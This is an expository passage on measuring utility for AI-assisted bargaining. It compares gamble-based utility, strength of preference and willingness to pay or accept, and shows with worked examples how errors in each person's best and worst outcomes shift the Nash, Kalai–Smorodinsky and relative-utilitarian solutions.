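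Weymark (2005) still defends Sen's position in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He admits that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but finds no compelling moral reason to accept cardinal utility on that basis. Greaves objects to adding a separate measure of well-being to the theorem because doing so assumes that "well-being" already has an exact meaning.

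Harsanyi also needed to compare Ana's units with Ben's, which bargaining does not require. But the shape of each person's utility curve matters for both Harsanyi's approach and bargaining, and that shape is what Sen and Harsanyi disagreed about.

### One curve measured in four ways

If strength of preference and utility measured from gambles (vNM utility) had the same shape in practice, the choice between them would matter less. They appeared to differ in early comparisons, but the difference may come from how the gambles were analysed. The researchers assumed expected utility theory in their analysis, and McCord and de Neufville reported in 1983 that different ways of measuring vNM utility disagreed with each other about as much as vNM utility disagreed with strength of preference.

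Wakker gives this as one of three reasons why separate functions v and u have become less popular. The other two are that v is hard to observe, and that a theory with two functions still contains expected utility theory and so conflicts with the Allais paradox. Wakker would keep a single utility function, valid with or without risk, and represent the rest of a person's attitude to risk by the weights they give to probabilities. He compares utility to mass, which became central to physics only after different methods of measurement were found to give the same result.

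Suppose cautious Ben values all hours equally but gives the better prize in a gamble a weight equal to the square of its probability, so an even chance counts as a quarter. In the probability-equivalent interview, he then gives exactly the same answers as sated Ben. The trade-off method can distinguish them because the probability weights cancel. Starting from 16 hours, sated Ben answered 36, 64 and 100, while cautious Ben answers 28, 40 and 52, and these equal steps show that his utility is linear. But if his caution takes the form of a transformation f, as in the table above, he also answers 36, 64 and 100, and only a direct question about strength of preference can distinguish him from sated Ben.

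The test is whether the trade-off method and direct questions about strength of preference give the same utility curve. Abdellaoui and colleagues interviewed 50 economics students near Paris, one at a time, and dropped three who seemed not to understand the instructions. In the trade-off questions, students compared gambles with a one-third chance of the better prize. Their answers produced six further amounts after a starting amount of 5,000 francs (about $830), and each step should add the same utility. To measure strength of preference, the researchers asked students which of two changes in wealth was more important. They adjusted the second change until students considered it as important as the first, then repeated this to get another series of amounts equally spaced in utility.

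| Steps above 5,000 francs | Trade-off method, mean in francs | Strength of preference, mean in francs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the trade-off answers) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.12 and 0.21. Both curves bend slightly, so each additional franc matters a little less than the one before.

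Students might have used the same rule of thumb for both tasks, so the experimenters also asked 34 of the 47 for two sets of certainty equivalents. The first set used gambles with a one-third chance of the better prize, a probability that people on average weight correctly, and the resulting curve agreed with the first two curves (p = 0.58). The second set used a two-thirds chance, and its curve did not agree with them. On average, students valued a gamble with a two-thirds chance of their top amount, and otherwise 5,000 francs, at 13,329 francs. Expected utility theory gives 13,329 francs a utility of 0.67, but the trade-off answers had given that utility to about 18,000 francs. The experimenters then replaced two thirds with 0.51, the weight that earlier research had found people give it. This lowered the utility of 13,329 francs to 0.51, and the four curves no longer differed significantly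 (p = 0.6).

This is the best evidence that one curve can serve both purposes, but it is not strong. The stakes were imaginary, and the weight of 0.51 was an average from other studies. The strength-of-preference amounts are all higher than the trade-off amounts. The experimenters can explain this as a side effect of using the first step as an anchor, but a larger sample might have found a real difference. They also tried lottery equivalents, a method that compares two gambles so that neither option is certain, but correcting for probability weighting made the disagreement worse. They attribute this to a known bias in questions that ask for a probability.

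The main limitation for bargaining is that the tests compared averages, so they don't show that the two curves agree for each student, and the individual curves varied widely. When the experimenters fitted a power function to each student's answers, the median power was 0.77 for the trade-off method and 0.64 for strength of preference. If we use these powers for Ben's hours, the Nash solution gives him 43.5 hours with the first and 39 with the second. This gap is much smaller than the one between cautious Ben and sated Ben, but some students' powers may have been far from these medians.

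### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Even if an AI knew everyone's vNM utilities exactly, people might not consider them the right basis for a deal. Testing this requires knowing the participants' utilities. In an experiment by Nydegger and Owen, pairs of students divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one student and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs split the chips 40 to 20, so that both students got 40 cents. The Nash solution would have given each student 30 chips, but this prediction assumes that utility is linear in money.

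Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe how they removed that assumption in a 1979 experiment. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its owner a 1 percent chance of a personal prize. Anyone who did not win got nothing, and so did both players if they failed to agree. Set a player's utility at 1 for the prize and 0 for nothing. By the expected-utility rule, 40 tickets are then worth

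0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

to anyone, however much their utility for money bends and however large the prize is. The players' vNM utilities are simply the shares of tickets, and the Nash solution is always 50/50.

The players bargained anonymously by computer. In some games both prizes were $1. In others, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75, so equal expected winnings would require giving 75% of the tickets to the player with the smaller prize. In some pairs both players knew both prizes, while in others each player knew only their own. In some games, the second player could take at most 60 tickets. The table shows how many more tickets the first player received, on average.

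| Prizes | Limit on second player | Both know both prizes (11 pairs) | Each knows only their own (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 tickets | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | none | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 tickets | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When players knew only their own prizes, they split the tickets almost evenly, as the Nash solution predicts. In games with a limit, the KS solution predicts that the first player will get 25 more tickets than the second, because the second player's best possible result is lower. No such lead appeared when the prizes were equal or hidden. But in the game without a limit, when players knew that their prizes were unequal, the one with the smaller prize got about two thirds of the tickets. Knowing the other player's prize doesn't change anyone's vNM utility, so no solution that depends only on vNM utilities can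 explain this effect. Probability weighting can't easily explain it either, because this knowledge gives players no reason to weight their own chances differently.

The even splits may not support Nash's solution. In a second experiment, Roth and Malouf had 46 pairs divide chips worth a few cents at most, and in some games the first player had to give up two chips for every one the second player received. If utility is linear for such small sums, the Nash solution gives the first player 75 chips and the second 37.5. Players who didn't know each other's payoffs mostly chose 50 each. People seem to divide equally whatever they can both see, whether that is tickets, chips or money. When they could see both chips and money, they usually settled somewhere between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money.

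*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews two follow-ups. In one, the experimenters stated the prizes in chips and hid what the other player's chips were worth. Unequal numbers of chips had no effect, although players could have used them in arguments just as they had used dollars. In the other, *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982), one player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and the experimenters varied who knew what. The results depended mostly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes. Roth and Schoumaker suspect that this knowledge changes what people expect the other side to accept. Someone who has got 80 percent in every previous negotiation will be hard to bargain with on equal terms, whatever their utilities are. More recently, Huang and colleagues also found, in *Fairness has less impact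 when agents are less informed*, that the influence of fairness on a deal depends on what the parties know.

One could object that players who care about equality get utility from it, so their share of the lottery tickets doesn't measure their full utility. Roth and Malouf reply that a theory of bargaining can't be tested if its defenders can adjust the utilities after seeing the outcome. That rule is good for testing predictions, but an AI trying to serve people would have to ask how they feel about the whole agreement, including what the others get.

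### Which quantity a bargain needs

If the Nash solution is supposed to model rational bargainers, attitude to risk belongs in it, because anyone who refuses to give way risks a breakdown. Suppose Ana and Ben are about to settle on 50 hours each when Ana demands one more. Ben can accept 49 hours, or insist on 50 and face a probability q that the talks collapse. Insisting is better for him if

(1 − q) × √0.50 > √0.49, so q < 1.0 percent

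Ana can accept 50 hours or insist on 51, and insisting is better for her as long as q, the chance that it ends the talks without a deal, is below 2.0 percent. She will accept a higher risk of breakdown than Ben will until they reach the Nash solution. The outcome is the same whether Ben gives way because he is sated or because he is cautious, so vNM utility is the right quantity here. However, the lottery-ticket experiments suggest that it won't predict what real people agree on when they know each other's stakes.

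Strength of preference seems the better quantity for an AI that computes the bargain itself. Such an AI doesn't need to expose anyone to a risk of breakdown, and the people who propose using one mostly want a fair outcome. John, for example, wants the outcome to reflect how much people care. Ben is cautious but values every hour equally, and a rule that uses his vNM utility takes almost 17 hours from him because he dislikes a coin toss that will never happen. If Wakker is right that caution mainly affects how people weight probabilities, an analyst can use the trade-off method to approximate strength of preference without relying on introspection. Otherwise, the analyst has to ask people directly how big an improvement is.

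Nash's proof may not apply if the numbers measure strength of preference. Suppose the couple who cannot decide between the park and the movies both feel about gambles as cautious Ben does, and each gets 1 from their favourite outing and 0 from the other. In vNM utility, a coin toss between the outings gives each of them 0.5. In strength of preference, each finds the toss only as good as something a quarter of the way up their scale, so it gives each of them 0.25. That point lies below the straight line joining the two outings, so the feasible set lacks the convexity that Nash's proof assumes.

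Their dislike of gambling is relevant in this case because they would actually face the toss. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that attitudes to risk are desires about how chances are distributed. On that view, a dislike of gambling should lower the value of a risky agreement but not of a certain one. Most plans an AI could offer have uncertain results, so it would need to know both how much people value the possible results and how they feel about the risk.

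## Estimating each person's best and worst attainable outcomes

However an AI measures utility, it also needs to know each person's ideal to compute the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A person's ideal is the most utility they could get from an agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. People almost never receive their ideal, so a mistake about it could easily go unnoticed.

Suppose Ana and Ben both value every hour equally, and the AI overestimates Ben's best outcome by 20 percent. If x is Ana's share of the hours, the KS condition becomes

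x = (1 − x) / 1.2, so x = 1 / 2.2 ≈ 0.455

Ben gets 54.5 hours instead of 50 because he needs more hours to reach the same fraction of his supposed best. The Nash product is still x(1 − x), so the Nash solution stays at 50.

The Nash solution avoids this error only if the AI's list of options is correct. If the list includes an imaginary option worth 1.2 to Ben and nothing to Ana, the AI will also treat lotteries that include that option as feasible. The Nash solution is then a coin toss between the imaginary option and 100 hours for Ana.

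Extremes matter even more in *relative utilitarianism*, which puts everyone's utilities on a 0-to-1 scale and picks the outcome with the largest sum. In bargaining, 0 can stand for the disagreement point and 1 for each person's best outcome. Overestimating Ben's best outcome now hurts him, because the method divides his gains by a larger number.

| Ben's utility | Rule | Ben's hours, correct best | Ben's hours, best 20% too high |
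|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nash | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Linear | KS | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| Linear | Relative utilitarianism | any split | 0 |
| Square root | Nash | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Square root | KS | 38.2 | 44.4 |
| Square root | Relative utilitarianism | 25.0 | 17.4 |

### Asking people

If an AI asks Ben for his best attainable outcome, his answer may be wrong. He knows what he wants, but he may not know what the AI can do or what other people would get without an agreement. In the earlier example, Ana's best was 80 hours because Ben was sure of 20, and she could not have worked this out from her own wishes. Ben may also have reasons to exaggerate.

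Even honest ratings depend on what else is on the list. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that a rating combines an item's position between the extremes shown with its rank among the items. In experiments, people rated the same square as larger when most of the other squares were small. Suppose Ben rates 60 hours on a list that runs from 0 to 100, and position and rank count equally. If the other options are 0, 70, 80, 90 and 100 hours, his rating is the average of 0.6 for position and 0.2 for rank, which is 0.4. If they are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100 hours, his score for rank rises to 0.8 and his rating to 0.7.

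The rank effect changes the curvature of Ben's measured utility, so it affects both solutions. The range effect only stretches his scale, which is harmless as long as the list includes his disagreement point and his ideal. But if the list stops at 80 hours, Ben may give 80 the top rating, and an AI that treats the top rating as his ideal will set the ideal too low.

People also misjudge extreme outcomes they have never experienced. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues had kidney patients on dialysis and similar healthy people report their moods repeatedly for a week. The two groups' moods were much alike, but the healthy people expected patients to feel far worse. Healthy people may still have good reasons to dread dialysis, since mood is not all that matters. But if they misjudge a condition that many people live with, their judgments of a life lasting 1,000 years are probably worse.

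In the probability-equivalent interview, such a mistake affects every answer, because Ben compares every outcome with a chance of the best one. If he imagines the best outcome as 20 percent better than it is, all his stated probabilities shrink by the same proportion. This doesn't change the Nash solution, but KS again gives him 54.5 hours.

### Searching for the highest estimate

If the AI has estimated Ben's utility for every option, it can estimate his best attainable utility by taking the highest estimate among the options that leave nobody else below their disagreement point. The result will usually be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also applies here. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is right on average.

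Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated the bias for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and by 1.54 with 10. The method in Cook (2026), *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, puts the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws at 5.02 standard deviations. Since the errors are symmetric, the highest of 100 estimates is too high by half of this on average, or 2.51.

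Suppose there are 100 equally good ways to spend all the hours on Ana, and 100 to spend them on Ben, each worth 1 on that person's scale. Ana has answered many questions, so the errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02. Ben has answered few, so his have a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the AI will estimate Ana's ideal at 1.05 and Ben's at 1.25. With these estimates, KS gives Ben 54.4 hours, although the two people differ only in how precisely the AI has measured them. If the errors were equally large for both, the biases would cancel on average.

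The bias is smaller when the options really differ. In Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), when three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the chosen option is on average 0.54 standard deviations worse than its estimate. For KS, the relevant error is instead the gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option, which may not be the option that looks best. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares the highest estimate with the true values of both options.

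Suppose the true values of Ben's 100 options vary as much as the errors do, and both are normally distributed. A formula in Arbuzov (2026), *Decision System Engineering*, implies that the option that looks best is on average 1.77 standard deviations worse than its estimate. The truly best option is on average 0.73 standard deviations better than the one that looks best, so the AI overestimates Ben's ideal by only 1.04.

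Statisticians often correct such estimates by *shrinkage*, which pulls each one towards the average of all of them. *SAGE* (2026), a paper about improving prompts for language models, multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by

b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ² is the variance of the true values and s² the variance of the error. In Ben's case b is one half. Shrinkage then gives the right value, on average, for the option that looks best, but it leaves his ideal 0.73 standard deviations too low. Being hard to measure would now cost him hours under KS instead of gaining him some. One could defend the lower figure as the most that the AI could knowingly do for Ben, but he would still get less because the AI knows less about him.

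The best correction also depends on how far apart the options are. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments in which someone picks the better of two treatments. The uncorrected maximum gave the least biased estimate of the truly best treatment's value when the treatments differed a lot. Estimating the bias by resampling the data and then subtracting it worked better when the differences were smaller. When the treatments were identical, picking the winner with one part of the data and estimating its value with another worked best.

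### Forecasting what an AI could bring about

An AI can only search through options that someone has described. If it will become much more capable, the best outcome for Ben may be something nobody has thought of yet, and the AI would have to forecast how good that outcome could be.

If the AI overestimates everyone's largest possible gain by the same proportion, the KS solution stays the same, because it compares the fractions of those gains that people receive. But progress may raise some people's ideals much more than others'. Ana may want a valley to stay as it is, which is already possible, while Ben wants to live for centuries. A forecast of rapid medical progress would raise Ben's ideal but not Ana's. If it doubled Ben's ideal in the linear example without changing what the hours are worth to him, KS would give him 66.7 hours.

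The AI would also have to decide which possibilities count. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive two versions of relative utilitarianism. One sets each person's 0 and 1 by the options currently available, and the other by everything possible in the situation. In their example, a monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults and may charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The table shows consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid minus what they pay.

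| | Students | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |
| Free of charge | $40,000 | $245,000 | $285,000 |

Total surplus is higher under the single price. But production costs nothing in this example, so the best possible outcome for buyers is to get the product free. If that outcome counts as 1, a single price lowers the students' utility from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' only from 0.25 to 0.33, so the method selects separate prices. If the scale covered only the two pricing policies, each person would have one option worth 1 and one worth 0, and the method would amount to a majority vote. The wider scale keeps information about how much people care, but for an AI it would depend on forecasts.

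### The worst efficient outcome

The bottom of the scale can be harder to find than the top. KS normally starts from the disagreement point, and *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) notes that the result depends strongly on it. If there is no natural disagreement point, one can instead use the *nadir point*, which lists each person's lowest utility among the efficient outcomes.

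The scale for each person's utility should exclude inefficient outcomes, because an AI could do many terrible things to someone that benefit nobody. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 to scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1, because adding options that are worse for everyone can change the result. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) avoids this problem by scaling each person's utility by its range over efficient outcomes only.

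With two people, Ben's worst efficient outcome is simply Ana's favourite, or the one he likes best if she has several. This shortcut can fail with three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo can choose among these outcomes:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben's favourite | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Cleo's favourite | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Compromise between Ana and Cleo | 8 | 0 | 8 |

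If the AI looks only at the three favourites, Ben's worst outcome seems to be 4. But the compromise is also efficient, and it gives him 0. If the AI correctly scales his utility from 0 to 10, relative utilitarianism picks the compromise, with a sum of 1.6 against 1.4 for each of the others. If the AI scales it from 4 to 10 instead, the compromise's sum drops to 0.93 and Ben's favourite wins.

The shortcut can also put the worst outcome too low. If Ana likes two outcomes equally and the AI picks the one that is worse for Ben, that outcome may not be efficient. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) warns of errors in both directions. Finding the true nadir requires searching the whole efficient frontier, including outcomes that are nobody's favourite. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that this search can't be reduced to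 maximising each party's utility separately.

Some problems have enough structure to make the search manageable. Gonczarowski and Segev study how to assign one object to each person. Deciding whether an efficient assignment could give Ben a particular object is computationally intractable in general, but they found a fast way to identify the worst object he could get. The algorithm goes through the objects from Ben's least favourite upwards and stops at the first one for which everyone else could have something they like better than it. An AI choosing among policies for a whole society would face a problem without such a simple structure.

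### Adding up the scaled utilities

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights in the sum of utilities. Relative utilitarianism sets each person's weight using the difference in their utility between their best and worst attainable outcomes. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that relative utilitarianism is a better bargaining solution than Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, because a group should treat risk as rationally as a person does.

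Suppose an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select a coin toss, although under expected utility theory a lottery can't be preferred to every one of its possible outcomes. They would select the toss even if it carried a 99 percent risk of destroying the item first. Relative utilitarianism would not select a toss with any such risk. Peitler proves that relative utilitarianism is the only solution that satisfies two conditions about randomisation and four more standard ones, including efficiency and invariance to scale.

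Many people would still call a toss fairer than giving the item to someone. Peitler replies that if people care about having a chance, their utilities should already reflect this, and that a toss remains acceptable for breaking ties. The sensitivity to errors is a bigger problem for an AI. When Ana and Ben both have linear utilities, every split of the hours has the same sum, so if the AI overestimates Ben's range by even 1 percent, it will give Ana everything.

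A person's range also depends on only two outcomes, their best and their worst. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argued in 2020 for dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation across all the options, which they saw as giving everyone an equal say. Another convention makes each person's utilities add up to 1, which is common in computational social choice according to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019).

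Suppose a town is choosing among ten plans. Ana likes five of them equally, Ben likes one of the others, and neither gets any value from the plans they don't like. If each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, Ben's plan has the same total utility as each of Ana's. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation (0.5 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben) makes each of Ana's plans worth 2 to her and Ben's plan worth 3.3 to him. If each person's utilities have to add up to 1 instead, those values are 0.2 and 1. Ben's plan wins under the last two methods because he likes only one plan, while Ana likes five.

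Using all the options makes one badly estimated extreme less important, but someone then has to decide what counts as a separate option. If the planners submit Ben's plan in five nearly identical versions, Ana and Ben each like five of 14 plans, and all of those plans tie. Measurement errors also inflate the standard deviation. If the errors in Ben's utilities vary as much as his true utilities, his standard deviation looks 41 percent too high and his weight falls by 29 percent. An analyst who knows how large the errors are can subtract their variance, which is simpler than correcting a maximum.

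### Side payments

People's best and worst attainable outcomes also depend on whether they can pay each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob, who are dividing a pile of tokens. Suppose there are 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob, and that both value money linearly and get nothing without an agreement. If they can only divide the tokens, Nash and KS both give them 50 each, which is worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If they can also make payments, Bob can take all the tokens and give Alice half of the $1 billion. Bob then does as well as he did under the even split, and Alice gets $500 million, far more than the $1 that all the tokens would be worth to her.

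With payments, the most Alice could get rises from $1 to $1 billion, so an AI that overlooked them would badly underestimate her ideal. Payments also turn the efficient frontier into a straight line, where every dollar Alice gains costs Bob a dollar. Nash and KS then both divide the total equally, so the AI no longer needs a separate estimate of each person's ideal. It still needs to know what the tokens are worth to Bob, because if it overestimated this by 20 percent, it would make him pay Alice $600 million and leave him with only $400 million.

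## Measuring value in money

To arrange a payment between two people, an AI has to know what each outcome is worth to them in dollars. Dollar values can also help when nobody will pay anything, because they measure an outcome's value without using gambles. Economists ask people for two such amounts. A person's *willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most they would pay to get something. Their *willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least they would take to give it up or go without it.

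### When dollars measure utility

Suppose Ben has w dollars, and his utility when he gets a share s of the AI's hours is

u = v(s) + k·w

Here v(s) is the value he gets from the hours, and k is the utility of one more dollar, which stays the same however many dollars he has. If m is the most he would pay for the share, paying it leaves him exactly as well off as before:

v(s) + k(w − m) = v(0) + k·w, so m = (v(s) − v(0)) / k

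If each extra dollar adds the same amount to a person's utility, his willingness to pay (WTP) for an outcome is the utility he gains from it divided by that amount. This is an affine transformation of his utility, so his dollar amounts are also a cardinal utility. His willingness to accept (WTA), the payment he would require to give up the outcome, equals his WTP.

An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so their k is smaller and they would pay more for the same benefit. Suppose Ana is much richer than Ben and would pay $100 for each hour, while he would pay $10. If x is Ana's share of the hours, the Nash product is 10,000x × 1,000(1 − x), which still peaks at 50 hours each. The KS solution is also an even split, because it divides the dollar value of each person's hours by the most that person would pay. A rule that maximises total WTP would give Ana all the hours.

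This assumes that the AI uses dollars only as a measure. If Ana could actually pay Ben, she would buy all the hours, as Bob did with the tokens.

Questions about payments can also separate sated Ben from cautious Ben, who give the same answers about gambles. Sated Ben would pay as much for his first 25 hours as for the other 75, while cautious Ben would pay three times as much for the other 75. But to read these answers as cardinal utilities, an analyst has to assume that utility is linear in money, which the answers cannot test. They only show which combinations of hours and money Ben finds equally good, and they would be the same if his utility were the square root of v(s) + k·w.

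That assumption is reasonable for small payments, but not for payments that take a large part of what someone has. Suppose Ben has $1,000 and his utility from money is its natural logarithm, so every doubling of his money is worth the same to him. He values every hour equally, and all 100 hours together add 1 to his utility. The most he would pay for a share s is then

m = 1,000 × (1 − e^(−s))

Ben would pay $393 for 50 hours but only $632 for 100. The second 50 hours are worth as much to him as the first, but each dollar matters more to him as he has fewer left. If an AI treated these amounts as utilities, it would conclude that each additional hour is worth less to him. Ana also values every hour equally, and she is so rich that her willingness to pay is almost exactly proportional to her hours. Both solutions would then give Ben about 44 hours instead of 50. His poverty doesn't cancel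 out here because it changes the shape of his measured utility curve as well as its unit.

His WTA is wrong in the opposite direction. He would want $649 to go without 50 hours and $1,718 to go without 100. With these figures, the best certain split gives him about 57 hours under Nash and 56 under KS. If the AI also considered lotteries, it would choose a coin toss for all 100 hours over any certain split.

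An analyst who knows how Ben's utility depends on money can convert his dollar amounts back into utilities. In this example, the logarithm of 1,000 minus the logarithm of what he has left after paying gives the correct utilities, 0.5 for 50 hours and 1 for 100. But the analyst must first measure Ben's utility for money, for instance with the trade-off method.

### Bidding against a random price

People may understate what they would pay if they expect their answer to set the price. To prevent this, experimenters often use a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. Ben states the most he would pay for a mug, and the experimenter draws a price at random. Ben buys the mug at the drawn price if it is no higher than his bid, and otherwise keeps his money. A seller states the lowest price they would accept and sells at the drawn price if it is at least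 that high.

Suppose the mug is worth $6 to Ben. Bidding $8 instead of $6 changes the outcome only when the price falls between $6 and $8, and then he pays more than the mug is worth to him. Bidding $4 changes the outcome only when the price falls between $4 and $6, and then he misses a mug he would have been glad to buy. So whatever the price, he never gains by misstating his value.

The penalty for a wrong bid can be small, though. If every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely, a bid of b dollars brings an average gain of

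(6b − b²/2) / 10

This is $1.80 for an honest bid of $6 and $1.75 for a bid of $5. Someone who is used to haggling may bid low out of habit and hardly notice the loss.

The proof also assumes that Ben knows what the good is worth to him. If the good is itself a gamble, his bid and the random price combine with it to form a larger gamble. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that someone who violates the independence condition of expected utility theory may then do better by misstating their value. The experimenter must also be able to sell the good at whatever price is drawn, which is easy with a mug but impossible with a different plan for Ben's town.

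### Buying prices and selling prices

If utility is linear in money, willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) are equal. In experiments, WTA is usually much higher. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates and hunting licences to nuclear waste repositories. The ratio of mean WTA to mean WTP averaged 7.17 across experiments, with a median of 2.60. These figures exclude a ratio of 2,858 from a study of food contaminated with salmonella. The ratio depended strongly on the type of good.

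| Type of good | Average ratio of WTA to WTP |
|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.4 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 2.0 |

Careless experiments do not seem to explain the high ratios. Ratios were not significantly lower when real money was at stake, and procedures that reward honest answers produced higher ratios. Students had lower ratios than the general public. A 2014 meta-analysis put the overall ratio at 3.28 and the ratio for environmental goods at 6.23. It analysed logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme values. It also found a smaller gap among people who had experience valuing the good in real markets.

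Standard economic theory can explain some large gaps. In the example with $1,000, Ben's WTA for all 100 hours was 2.7 times his WTP because he could not pay more than he had, while nothing limited what he could ask for. Economists call this an income effect. It almost disappears when the stakes are small: for a single hour, Ben would pay $9.95 and accept $10.05. A lack of substitutes can also widen the gap. If money can't buy anything like a lost wilderness, someone may want an enormous sum to give it up, even if they could pay only a little to save it. Neither explanation works well for a mug, which costs little and is easy to replace.

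Loss aversion is the usual explanation for why people demand more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy one. Suppose losses weigh λ times as much as gains, and a mug would be worth G dollars if both weighed the same. A seller wants at least λG dollars because she loses the mug, while a buyer will pay at most G/λ because he loses money. The selling price is therefore λ² times the buying price. If λ = 2, the seller of a $5 mug wants at least $10, and a buyer will pay at most $2.50.

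The gap may also arise because participants misunderstand the procedure. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) trained people extensively in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, let them practise for real money and kept their answers anonymous. The gap for mugs vanished. However, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the practice rounds, in which people valued lotteries, had shown a persistent gap. When they repeated the experiment, they also found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs.

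In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010), Plott and Zeiler answered that they had used the lotteries only for training and that participants still misunderstood them. Some of these "lotteries" always paid the same sum, so the only sensible answer was that sum, give or take the smallest permitted step. About 23 percent of the answers in the repeat experiment were wrong by this standard, compared with 3.4 percent in the original. When the prize was uncertain, sellers were more likely to name the highest possible prize or more, and buyers the lowest possible prize or less. Plott and Zeiler suggest that people may become more optimistic about a lottery when they are selling it. If so, buyers and sellers are not valuing the same thing, but this conjecture is based on a small minority of extreme answers.

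The result for mugs has not always replicated either. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) followed the same design and found a gap for mugs, even among people who had never made a clearly irrational choice in the practice rounds. They also found a gap for USB sticks. Training may reduce the gap, but an AI could not rely on it to make the two amounts equal.

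### Two numbers that barely correlate

The gap would be easy to correct for if everyone's WTA were, say, twice their WTP. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, tested whether the two are related. They surveyed a representative sample of 4,000 American adults and asked each to both buy and sell lottery tickets for real stakes. One ticket, for example, gave an even chance of about $10 or nothing.

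On average, people would sell a ticket for 90 percent of its expected value and buy it for 68 percent. But 30 percent of participants asked less as sellers than they offered as buyers. This share could be as low as 15 percent, because the survey recorded prices only within ranges. The correlation between people's selling prices (WTA) and buying prices (WTP) was −0.11 after correcting for measurement error, so people who offered a lot for a ticket were no more likely than others to ask a lot for it.

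People who asked a high price for one ticket tended to ask a high price for the other, so the answers weren't random. WTA and WTP clearly rose together only among people who scored in the top 5 percent on a short intelligence test, where the correlation was 0.32. Earlier experiments, mostly small, had found weak positive correlations.

People who disliked gambles with possible losses did not have a larger gap between WTA and WTP on any of the three measures of loss aversion that Chapman and colleagues used. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of Americans were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted some gambles that lose money on average. An AI that divided everyone's selling price by a standard factor for loss aversion would therefore apply the wrong correction to many people's prices.

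The survey also casts doubt on the gamble interviews. People's selling prices were strongly related to their certainty equivalents, with correlations of about 0.66 in absolute value. Their buying prices were instead related to the answers they gave when the certain amount was fixed and they had to say how large a prize would make a gamble equally good. The certainty equivalents and the prize answers were almost unrelated, although both are supposed to measure attitude to risk. This fits Hershey and Schoemaker's idea that people treat the fixed option as something they already own. If so, an analyst who asks for a certainty equivalent may in effect be asking for a selling price.

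### When one person owns what the other wants

Suppose the AI has always worked for Ben on Mondays, and Ana would pay up to $100 to have Mondays instead. Ben would pay at most $50 for Mondays if he didn't have them, but he wants $130 to give them up. The ratio of Ben's two amounts, 2.6, equals the median in Horowitz and McConnell's review.

If the AI uses WTP for both people, Mondays are worth twice as much to Ana as to Ben, and both bargaining solutions have her buy them for $75. But that is $55 less than the minimum Ben would accept. If the AI uses his WTA, no price suits both of them, so Ben keeps Mondays. Ana would also have kept them if she had owned them from the start. When a deal is possible under either measure, the choice of measure still affects the price. If Ana would pay $200, she and Ben would settle on $125 using his WTP and $165 using his WTA.

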